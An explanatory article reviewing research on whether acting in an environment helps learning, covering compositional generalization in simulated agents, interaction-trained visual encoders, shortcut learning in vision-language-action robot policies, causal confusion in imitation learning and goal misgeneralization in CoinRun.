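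In one task, the agent learned to lift 30 kinds of object but practised putting only 20 of them on a bed or a tray. When the researchers told it to put the other ten there, it succeeded over 90% of the time. It had never received those instructions during training, so it must have combined what it knew about the objects with what it knew about putting things down.

To find out what made this possible, Hill and colleagues built a similar task in a flat 9-by-9 grid, which the agent saw from above. They also made the task harder by training agents to put only three objects and testing them on seven others. They trained five agents in each condition.

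| Environment | Accuracy in training | Accuracy with new combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Grid, fixed view from above | 99% | 40% |
| Grid, view centred on the agent | 93% | 60% |
| 3D room | 99% | 63% |

Centring the view on the agent closed 20 points of the 23-point gap between the grid and the room. The centred view covered only 5 by 5 squares, so the agent often couldn't see the bed, and having to remember where things were might have made it learn more robustly. The researchers tested this possibility with a centred view large enough to keep the whole room visible. Accuracy was 64%, so the limited view wasn't the cause.

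Hill and colleagues think the centred view helps because the agent always appears in the same part of the image. With a fixed view, the agent can be on any of 81 squares, and it has to learn what a bed two squares to its left looks like from each of them. With a centred view, a bed two squares to its left always appears in the same place in the image.

Viewpoint can explain the differences between the three conditions, but acting can't, because the agents moved and carried objects in all of them. A passive learner gets much the same viewpoint from head-camera video. Results varied a lot between agents, with a standard deviation of 14 points in both grid conditions, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

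The variety of training objects mattered too. In another task, the agent had to obey instructions such as "find something that is not a box" in a room with two objects. After practising this kind of instruction with six objects, it was right 40% of the time with new ones, which is worse than guessing. Its accuracy rose to 60% after practice with 40 objects and to 78% with 100. The agents could all act in the same ways, but being able to act didn't make up for a lack of variety.

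One experiment compared an agent with a classifier that couldn't act. Given a colour and shape, such as "red hat", each had to identify which of two objects matched. They trained on 96 of 100 combinations and were tested on the other four, which were hats and ice lollies in red and green. The classifier saw a single image from the agent's starting position and got 80% of the new combinations right. The agent, which could walk up to the objects, got 100%.

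This is the paper's best evidence for acting, but the agent also saw many more images, from closer and from several angles. Hill and colleagues call this an implicit form of data augmentation. They didn't train a classifier on frames an agent had recorded, so the result doesn't show whether the agent needed to choose its own views. The same doubt applies to a result Quanta Magazine reported, in which an agent that interacted with its environment was nearly 12% better at detecting objects than the traditional approach.

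### Learning how to experiment

An agent that can move things still has to work out which experiments are worth doing. *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure* (2021) describes agents that had to learn this. On the hard levels, agents learned nothing unless training included explanations of their rewards. Explanations of the objects' properties didn't help on their own at those levels, but adding them to the reward explanations improved learning further. In the paper's other 3D tasks, property explanations helped more than reward explanations.

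So the ability to intervene was not enough. An explanation can identify the feature that matters when the agent's own experience does not. In the stars and moons example, telling a learner that a picture shows a star because of its shape would rule out the location rule, just as a star in an unusual corner would. But someone has to know the right feature to write the explanation, just as someone has to know a spurious cue to label it.

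Watching may also teach an agent how to experiment. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023) reports that purely passive training can teach strategies for finding and using causes, particularly when the training includes explanations. To use these strategies, the agent must still be able to act when it is tested.

Suppose the demonstrations show someone trying switches one at a time to find the one that turns on a lamp, and then using it. A learner that only remembers which switch worked will fail in a new room. A learner that copies the whole procedure can find the right switch there, even though it never ran an experiment during training. It still has to act to find the switch, but it does so after training.

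The researchers expect agents with some active training to develop more robust strategies than purely passive ones. They leave open whether passive learning would work in environments less simplified than theirs.

### Visual features learned by interaction

Acting might also help an encoder learn better visual features. Several groups have trained encoders on what a robot or simulated agent saw while it acted. Researchers can replay the same frames to a second network, which allows a version of the kitten experiment.

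In *The Curious Robot*, Pinto, Gandhi and colleagues (2016) used a robot that grasped, pushed and pressed objects on a table. Their network learned to predict whether a grasp would succeed, which push had changed the scene between two pictures, and how an object would respond to pressure. It also learned to match different views of the same object.

In *Learning Generalizable Visual Representations via Interactive Gameplay*, Weihs, Kembhavi and colleagues (2019) trained agents in simulated homes to hide objects from each other and to find them. In *ALP*, Liang, Han and colleagues (2023) trained an agent to explore 3D scans of real homes. The agent's encoder learned from rewards for reaching unfamiliar views and from predicting which movements the agent had made between frames.

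All three compared their encoder with one that learned from the agent's images but not its actions, and with one trained on ImageNet photographs. The figures for Liang and colleagues are detection scores out of 100, and the others are accuracies.

| Study | Test | Learned by acting | Agent's images, no actions | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pinto and colleagues | Photographs of 25 kinds of household object | 35.4% | 29.6% | 62.5% |
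| Weihs and colleagues | Photographs of 397 kinds of scene | 19.6% | 2.3% | 41.1% |
| Liang and colleagues | Finding objects in unfamiliar homes | 50.3 | 43.0 | 50.7 |

The encoders that learned by acting beat the controls every time. But the controls also had different training tasks, and a poor choice of task could make the images look less useful than they are.

The control in the robot experiment was an autoencoder, trained only to reconstruct its input. Much of the benefit came from the images alone. A network with no pretraining scored 25.0% on the household objects. Pretraining as an autoencoder raised this by 4.6 points, and the robot's tasks added another 5.8. On a second set of object images, the autoencoder gained 18.9 points and the robot's tasks added only 3.6.

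Pinto and colleagues also left out one kind of interaction at a time. Without grasping, accuracy on household objects fell from 35.4% to 30.9%. Without pushing, it was 35.6%, so pushing didn't help on this test, though it helped on one of the other two. Grasping may be more useful because whether a grasp succeeds depends on the object's shape.

The control's 2.3% in the hide-and-seek experiment is weaker evidence than it looks. The control network was trained on exactly the images that the agent had seen, but it learned from labels to name the objects in them. Learning to name objects does little to make a network encode a room's layout, which helps to identify a scene. The agent's encoder also had extra training tasks, such as predicting the next image from the current one and the action taken. Weihs and colleagues added these because rewards alone were too noisy to train a good encoder.

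The encoder learned these extra tasks from saved records, each with an image, an action and the image that followed. Another network could learn from the same records without acting. This suggests that some of the benefit comes from having a log of the actions, which ordinary video lacks but a robot's recordings can include.

### A closer match to the kittens

Liang and colleagues made the fairest comparison. They recorded about 8 million frames from their agent's exploration and trained a standard contrastive method, SimCLR, on them. After training every network further on the same labelled images, they tested it in homes used in training and in five new ones. They also tested each of the agent's two training signals separately. A detection counted as correct if the area shared by the predicted and true boxes was at least half of the total area the two boxes covered.

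| Encoder's first stage of training | Familiar homes | New homes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.0 | 38.2 |
| Recorded frames, SimCLR | 85.6 | 43.0 |
| Agent's frames, predicting movements only | 86.1 | 42.3 |
| Agent's frames, exploration reward only | 88.6 | 46.6 |
| Agent's frames, both signals | 88.0 | 50.3 |
| ImageNet photographs, SimCLR | 87.2 | 50.7 |

The encoders hardly differed in familiar homes, so an in-distribution test would have missed the effect. In new homes, the encoder with both signals scored 7.3 points higher than SimCLR on the same frames. An encoder that only predicted movements did slightly worse than SimCLR, so action data wasn't enough by itself.

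The size of the advantage also depends on how many movements the model predicts at a time. The best version predicted eight. Versions that predicted four and sixteen scored 45.9 and 46.9 respectively, which would reduce the lead over SimCLR to between 3 and 4 points. The result therefore supports a modest benefit from the agent's training signals.

Choosing which images to label had an effect of similar size. When Liang and colleagues kept the encoder fixed and took the labelled images from different exploration methods, scores in new homes ranged from 44.8 to 50.3, with the highest coming from their own agent's images. The kitten experiment excluded this kind of advantage by giving both animals the same views.

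Encoders trained on ImageNet's separate photographs did far better than encoders trained by acting in the first two studies and about equally well in the third, where the agent had the advantage of training in homes like those in the test. The 2016 study used AlexNet as its ImageNet network, which is much weaker than current encoders, so today's gap is probably larger. However, the agent's encoder was better at estimating depth in new homes, with a typical error of 0.305, compared with 0.352 for SimCLR trained on ImageNet. This is plausible because movement reveals depth.

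None of these tests put familiar objects in front of misleading backgrounds. Liang and colleagues' agent could only step forward and turn, so it couldn't move objects out of their usual surroundings, such as a toilet out of a bathroom. Pinto and colleagues' robot moved objects but kept them on a table. The hide-and-seek agents had the best opportunity to create unusual combinations, because they were rewarded for hiding objects where another agent wouldn't look, such as inside a drawer or behind a television. Weihs and colleagues didn't measure whether this made their encoder less dependent on an object's usual surroundings.

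## Do embodied data have spurious correlations of their own?

Robots seldom collect their training data by putting cups in random places, which would break the link between cups and tables. Usually a person steers a robot arm through the same task many times, in one room and with fixed cameras, and a network learns to imitate the recordings. Recordings of people have a similar weakness, because people do most things in the usual places.

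In action recognition, a network has to name what someone in a video is doing. Most clips of basketball show a court and most clips of swimming show a pool, so the network can often name the action from one frame of the surroundings. Training then does little to make it learn the movements, even though the video shows them. In *RESOUND*, Li, Li and Vasconcelos (2018) tried to remove this cue with Diving48, a dataset made up entirely of competitive dives. A pool appears in every class, so the network has to tell the dives apart by their movements.

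### Robots that follow the scene

A robot policy is a network that turns camera images, and often a written instruction, into movements. Many recent policies are vision-language-action models, which start from a network pretrained on images and text. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) told three policies in a simulator to put a spoon on a towel. All three consistently went to pick up a Coke can instead.

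The policies had learned from Open X-Embodiment, a collection of over a million robot recordings that many laboratories made separately. The spoon task comes from one part of the collection, Bridge, and the coke task occurs only in another, RT-1. Xing and colleagues interpret the mistake as a shortcut, in which the policies choose a task by how the scene looks and disregard the instruction.

They then deliberately created such a link on a real robot. A tissue bag and a snack bag both lay on the table. The arm put the tissue bag on a plate in 20 demonstrations filmed by the left camera, and the snack bag in 20 filmed by the right camera. The researchers used these recordings to fine-tune π0, a vision-language-action model pretrained on large robot datasets, and then swapped the cameras. The robot succeeded in only 20% of attempts.

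People scored videos of the attempts to check whether the robot was following the camera, since it could have failed for other reasons. An attempt got 1 if the robot clearly performed the task that went with the camera, 0.5 if its behaviour was ambiguous, and 0 if it tried to follow the instruction. The average score was 0.6. As with the cows and camels, the robot couldn't learn from the demonstrations which cue mattered, because the camera and the instruction always indicated the same task.

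### Little variety and little overlap

Xing and colleagues measured whether Open X-Embodiment has the same structure on a larger scale. They took 27 of its parts, used pretrained encoders to turn the first image of each recording into a code, and calculated

diversity = 1 / average of exp(−t‖a − b‖²)

Here a and b are the codes of two randomly chosen recordings from the same part, and t sets how close two codes must be to count as similar. The score is 1 if all the images have the same code, and it rises as the codes spread out. Every part scored far below common image collections such as ImageNet. Even DROID, a recent robot dataset designed for variety, scored several orders of magnitude lower.

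The exponential exaggerates such differences. The main comparison used t = 20, so if all pairs of images were equally far apart, increasing their squared distance from 0.5 to 1 would multiply the score by about 22,000. The ranking is therefore more informative than the size of the gap.

The parts also have little in common. In a plot of the image codes, the parts formed separate clusters, while ordinary image collections were intermingled. Of 182,158 tasks, only 165 occurred in more than one part, and only 3.7% of pairs of parts shared any task. Laboratories may word the same task differently, which would make the overlap look smaller than it is. In fact, the instruction codes were closer together across parts than caption codes were across image collections, since most of the tasks involve picking up, putting down, opening or closing things.

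Correlations can arise within a single part too. In one dataset from a Berkeley laboratory, people's activity changed the background over time, and the robot's tasks changed over the same periods. In another, each scene had its own tasks. A third had occasional changes in lighting, but these were unrelated to the tasks and so didn't create a shortcut.

### One bit that variety cannot remove

To see how this structure produces a spurious correlation, let u be the task and v the camera viewpoint. Entropy, H, measures uncertainty in bits. It is 1 bit for two equally likely values, 2 bits for four, and zero for a fixed value. Mutual information, I(u, v), is the average number of bits that one factor reveals about the other. Xing and colleagues normalise it so that it runs from 0 to 1:

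normalised information = 2 I(u, v) / (H(u) + H(v))

Suppose a collection has two parts of equal size that share no tasks and no viewpoints, and that within each part the task is independent of the viewpoint. The viewpoint then reveals which part a recording came from and nothing else, so the mutual information is exactly 1 bit. The entropy of each factor over the whole collection is its average entropy in the two parts, plus 1 bit for the choice of part. If C is the sum of the four entropies (two factors in two parts), then H(u) + H(v) = C/2 + 2, and

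normalised information = 4 / (C + 4)

The table gives the result when each factor takes equally likely values in each part.

| Values of each factor in each part | C | Mutual information | Normalised information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 bit | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 bit | 1/2 |
| 4 | 8 | 1 bit | 1/3 |
| 16 | 16 | 1 bit | 1/5 |

Suppose a dataset has two parts that share no viewpoints or tasks. If each part has one viewpoint and one task, the viewpoint determines the task. If each has four of both, the viewpoint narrows eight possible tasks to four, and the policy needs another cue, such as the instruction, to choose among those. More variety within each part therefore weakens the shortcut, but the viewpoint still provides one full bit of information about the task, which only overlap between the parts can remove.

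Even when the parts of a dataset share all their tasks and viewpoints, viewpoint can still be correlated with task. Xing and colleagues give an upper limit on the normalised information for overlapping parts that falls to zero in this case, but a simple example exceeds it. In the example, both parts contain the same two tasks and the same two viewpoints, and the first task and the first viewpoint each make up 90% of one part and 10% of the other. The viewpoint then carries 0.32 bits about the task. As with pooled photographs, the link depends on the proportions, and it disappears if either the tasks or the viewpoints occur in the same proportions in both parts.

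### Changing the link in a simulator

The researchers tested these ideas with LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. They chose ten tasks in which the arm has to put a bowl on a red plate. The tasks differ in where the bowl starts and in the matching instruction. There were 200 demonstrations per task. Each training set had two parts, each with its own starting positions for the bowl and its own range of camera viewpoints. In the test, the bowl started in positions from one part while the camera used viewpoints from the other.

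The three policies trained were π0, a smaller vision-language-action model called MiniVLA, and Diffusion Policy, which receives images but no instructions. Widening the range of viewpoints within each part, or moving the two ranges closer together, made all three rely less on the shortcut. Each policy went from no successes to some. Reliance on the shortcut fell before success rose, so a policy could stop following the camera and still fail at the task.

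Adding more bowl positions to each part helped the two policies that received instructions but not Diffusion Policy, which received none. Xing and colleagues suggest that without an instruction, the network has difficulty learning which image features matter.

These experiments show the direction of the effects better than their size. The researchers deliberately chose viewpoints near where the policies' behaviour switched. Widening the range of training viewpoints also brings it closer to the test viewpoint, which makes the test easier even if the link between viewpoint and task stays as strong.

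More variety can also do harm. When the researchers increased the number of viewpoints from two to ten but gave each task its own viewpoint, MiniVLA's success in the test fell to zero. The viewpoint now identified the exact task. A laboratory that moves its camera for each new task would produce the same problem.

The distance between the parts of a dataset may also matter. Xing and colleagues argue that a model picks up a factor more easily when the factor's values lie further apart. In Open X-Embodiment, images differ more from one part to another than instructions do, which could explain why policies follow the scene rather than the instruction.

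### Adding the missing combinations

The researchers tried two remedies for the tissue bag and the snack bag. First, they added demonstrations with a third object, filmed by both cameras. Second, they used an image generator to recreate each recorded image as if the other camera had taken it.

| Training data | Shortcut score | Success with cameras swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Original demonstrations | 0.6 | 20% |
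| With a third object, filmed by both cameras | 0 | 75% |
| With generated views from the other camera | 0.15 | 55% |

The result for the third object is surprising because the new demonstrations never show the tissue bag task from the right or the snack bag task from the left. They only weaken the correlation between viewpoint and task. If the third object appears in half of all the recordings, split evenly between the cameras, the viewpoint gives half a bit of information about the task instead of one bit. The policy could still fit every recording by using the viewpoint to choose the task, except when the instruction names the third object. Instead, it apparently learned the simpler rule of always following the instruction.

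Each percentage probably comes from about 20 attempts, ten for each swapped pairing, so the difference between 55% and 75% could be chance. The improvement from 20% to 75% is much harder to attribute to chance.

In another experiment, bananas always appeared with the left camera and a yellow tablecloth, and watermelons with the right camera and a bare table. A program cut out the fruits and swapped them between the recordings, which reduced the shortcut score from 0.8 to 0.25 on the real robot. A similar edit in the simulator reduced it only from 1.0 to 0.68. Both methods are forms of targeted augmentation. Nobody has shown that they work on all of Open X-Embodiment, and Xing and colleagues acknowledge that they did not identify the specific correlations that policies learn from that dataset.

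### Mistaking an effect for a cause

Embodied data can contain a kind of shortcut that separate photographs don't, because each action changes what the camera records next. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with a network that learns to drive from recordings of a human driver. The images show the road and a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes, so the network can predict the driver's braking well from the light. When the network drives, however, the light comes on only after it has braked, so the light gives it no cue to start braking for a pedestrian. If the dashboard is covered during training, the network has to learn from the road instead.

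The same thing can happen without a light if the network can infer its own previous action. Suppose a 50-second recording has ten images per second, and the driver brakes once, for five seconds. The rule "repeat the previous action" is wrong on only two of the 500 images, when the braking starts and when it ends, but a car that follows it will never start braking. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem, and *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) also describes it as latching.

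To test for the effect, de Haan and colleagues trained networks to imitate an expert on simple control tasks and video games. They also gave some networks the expert's previous action, shown in the games as a symbol on the screen. These networks either needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the others or never did. In Pong, they predicted the expert's actions in new recordings more accurately than the other networks but scored lower when they played.

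De Haan and colleagues cite an earlier experiment that showed the same pattern in a realistic driving simulator. One of its two networks received the car's past positions and the other did not.

| Measure | With past positions | Without past positions |
|---|---|---|
| Error in predicting recorded driving (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
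| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

The network with more information predicted the recordings better but drove worse on all three driving measures. The number of collisions varied a lot, however, with a spread of 5.72 around the average of 6.49. The result is consistent with causal confusion but doesn't prove it, because nobody intervened on the past positions to check how the network used them.

An in-distribution test can't detect this shortcut, because in recordings of an expert the previous action does predict the next one. This stops being true only when the network takes control and the previous action is its own.

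De Haan and colleagues' remedy is to intervene. They train one policy that works with any subset of the input factors, then run it with different subsets to find the one that earns the most reward. With n factors there are 2ⁿ subsets, so the method estimates how much each factor contributes instead of trying every subset. Another version asks the expert what to do in situations where the subsets lead to different actions. Both versions need information that the recordings lack. They also need the factors as separate inputs, which raw images do not provide. The copycat paper proposed a different remedy that worked well on six control tasks, but its improvement on tasks with images was not yet significant.

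### Agents that collect their own experience

An agent that learns by trial and error has no expert to copy, so it avoids this problem, but it can still learn a shortcut. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco and colleagues (2022) trained agents to play CoinRun, a platform game with computer-generated levels. The agents earned their reward by reaching a coin, which was always at the far end of the level during training. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agents still ran to the end of the level, often without collecting it.

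The agents chose all their own movements in training and experienced the consequences. But "get the coin" and "run to the end" earned the same reward on every level. The agents could not move the coin, so no amount of exploration would have separated it from the end of the level. Only the designers could do that, by moving the coin in some training levels.

### How current robot models fail

By 2025, several vision-language-action models succeeded at over 90% of the standard LIBERO tasks. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that these tests use the same tasks as the training data, with only slight changes in where the objects start. It and *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) therefore make larger changes. The table shows success rates for some of the ten models in *LIBERO-Plus*.

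| Model | Original tasks | Camera moved | Robot starts in another pose | Instruction reworded | Background changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 59.7% | 37.2% | 81.5% | 92.4% |
| OpenVLA-OFT without wrist camera | 95.3% | 16.8% | 43.7% | 73.2% | 92.5% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 15.8% | 6.6% | 61.0% | 78.5% |
| UniVLA | 95.2% | 4.3% | 50.3% | 71.8% | 80.0% |

Changing the background, the best-known problem for image classifiers, did fairly little harm to these four models. Changing the camera position or the robot's starting pose did much more. A drop in success is not by itself evidence of a shortcut, because a policy that has learned from one camera may be unable to translate a new view into the right movements.

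How the robot fails is more informative. Zhou and colleagues replaced a bottle of salad dressing with a can of soup, and the policy picked up the soup. When they removed the bottle altogether, the arm still reached for the place where it usually stood and closed on nothing. When they moved objects, the arm went to the old position. Two of the models never succeeded once the displacement exceeded 0.2 simulator units, while π0.5, a successor of π0, still had some successes up to about 0.4. One would expect these failures if the policies had learned to reach for a position instead of an object.

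The instruction also had less influence than it should have. When Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT a blank instruction, its success on one group of tasks hardly changed. When they kept the scene the same but changed the goal object, for example from alphabet soup to tomato sauce, success fell almost to zero, and the robot tended to carry out the original task. In the other study, a policy given a string of random letters made nearly the same movements as before. If a scene always comes with the same task in training, the movements can be predicted from the scene alone.

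The models do make some use of language. *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models with 22 kinds of disturbance and found that adding distracting text to the instruction reduced OpenVLA-OFT's success to 0.4% of its normal level. The words evidently affect its movements, even though it can manage some tasks without them. Five of the other models kept roughly 60 to 73% of their normal success. The seven models' success rates ranged from 79% to 97% on undisturbed tasks and from 40% to 63% when averaged over all the disturbances. Many of these disturbances, such as blurred images and delayed movements, test general robustness rather than shortcuts.

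More varied training data helps. Fei and colleagues further trained OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 successful demonstrations with varied conditions. On their full benchmark, success with a moved camera rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, but success with a different starting pose rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%. As with CLIP and drawings, some of the gain comes from making the training data more like the test data.

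Models from 2026 do better overall, but each handles some changes much worse than others. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8% success on LIBERO-Plus, including 96.2% with other starting poses but only 60.9% with a moved camera. A model in *RoboSeed* (2026) reached 80.0% without training on the varied conditions, with above 94% for changes in lighting and background but near 61% for starting poses and 66% for camera positions. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a model whose success rate did not fall when the instruction was reworded but was only 9.8% after the camera moved. Making a model more robust to one kind of change evidently does not necessarily make it more robust to another.

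### Teaching a policy where to look

Sun, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Foveated Perception for Mitigating Shortcut Learning in Robotic Foundation Models*, suggest that policies learn shortcuts because demonstrations show which movements to make but not which parts of the image to use. Their method supplies this missing information. People mark the relevant objects and the robot in a set of recordings, and a small network learns to produce such markings for new images. During fine-tuning, the loss has an extra term:

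total loss = action loss + λ × (difference between the policy's attention and the marked regions)

Attention here means the weight the policy's network gives to each part of the image. If the two terms push the weights in conflicting directions, the method removes the conflicting part from the attention term's push. After training, the robot runs without the extra network.

Sun and colleagues tested four models on eight simulated tasks, then added three to five unrelated objects to the tabletop. The table shows averages of the published success rates over the eight tasks.

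| Model | Usual scene, ordinary training | Extra objects, ordinary training | Usual scene, guided attention | Extra objects, guided attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 78% | 34% | 82% | 64% |
| OpenVLA | 61% | 27% | 65% | 50% |
| π0.5 | 83% | 41% | 88% | 71% |
| Motus | 86% | 53% | 89% | 79% |

On a real robot with five tasks, guided attention raised π0.5's average success rate from 27% to 53% with distracting changes and from 60% to 69% without them. Each task's figure comes from 30 attempts.

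The gains are large and consistent, but most of these tests do not break a known spurious correlation. The extra objects in the simulator were new and randomly placed, so a policy could have failed because they were unfamiliar, not because it relied on a cue from training. One real-world task comes closer to breaking such a correlation, because the robot had to put a folded garment in a cabinet whose right-hand door was closed in every demonstration. When that door was open, the robot succeeded in 23% of attempts with ordinary training and 53% with guided attention.

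People don't have to name the misleading cue to use guided attention, but they still have to mark what is relevant. These markings can't correct every shortcut in robot data. A policy that always reaches for the place where a bottle stood during training may need to learn from bottles in other places, however well its attention matches the markings.
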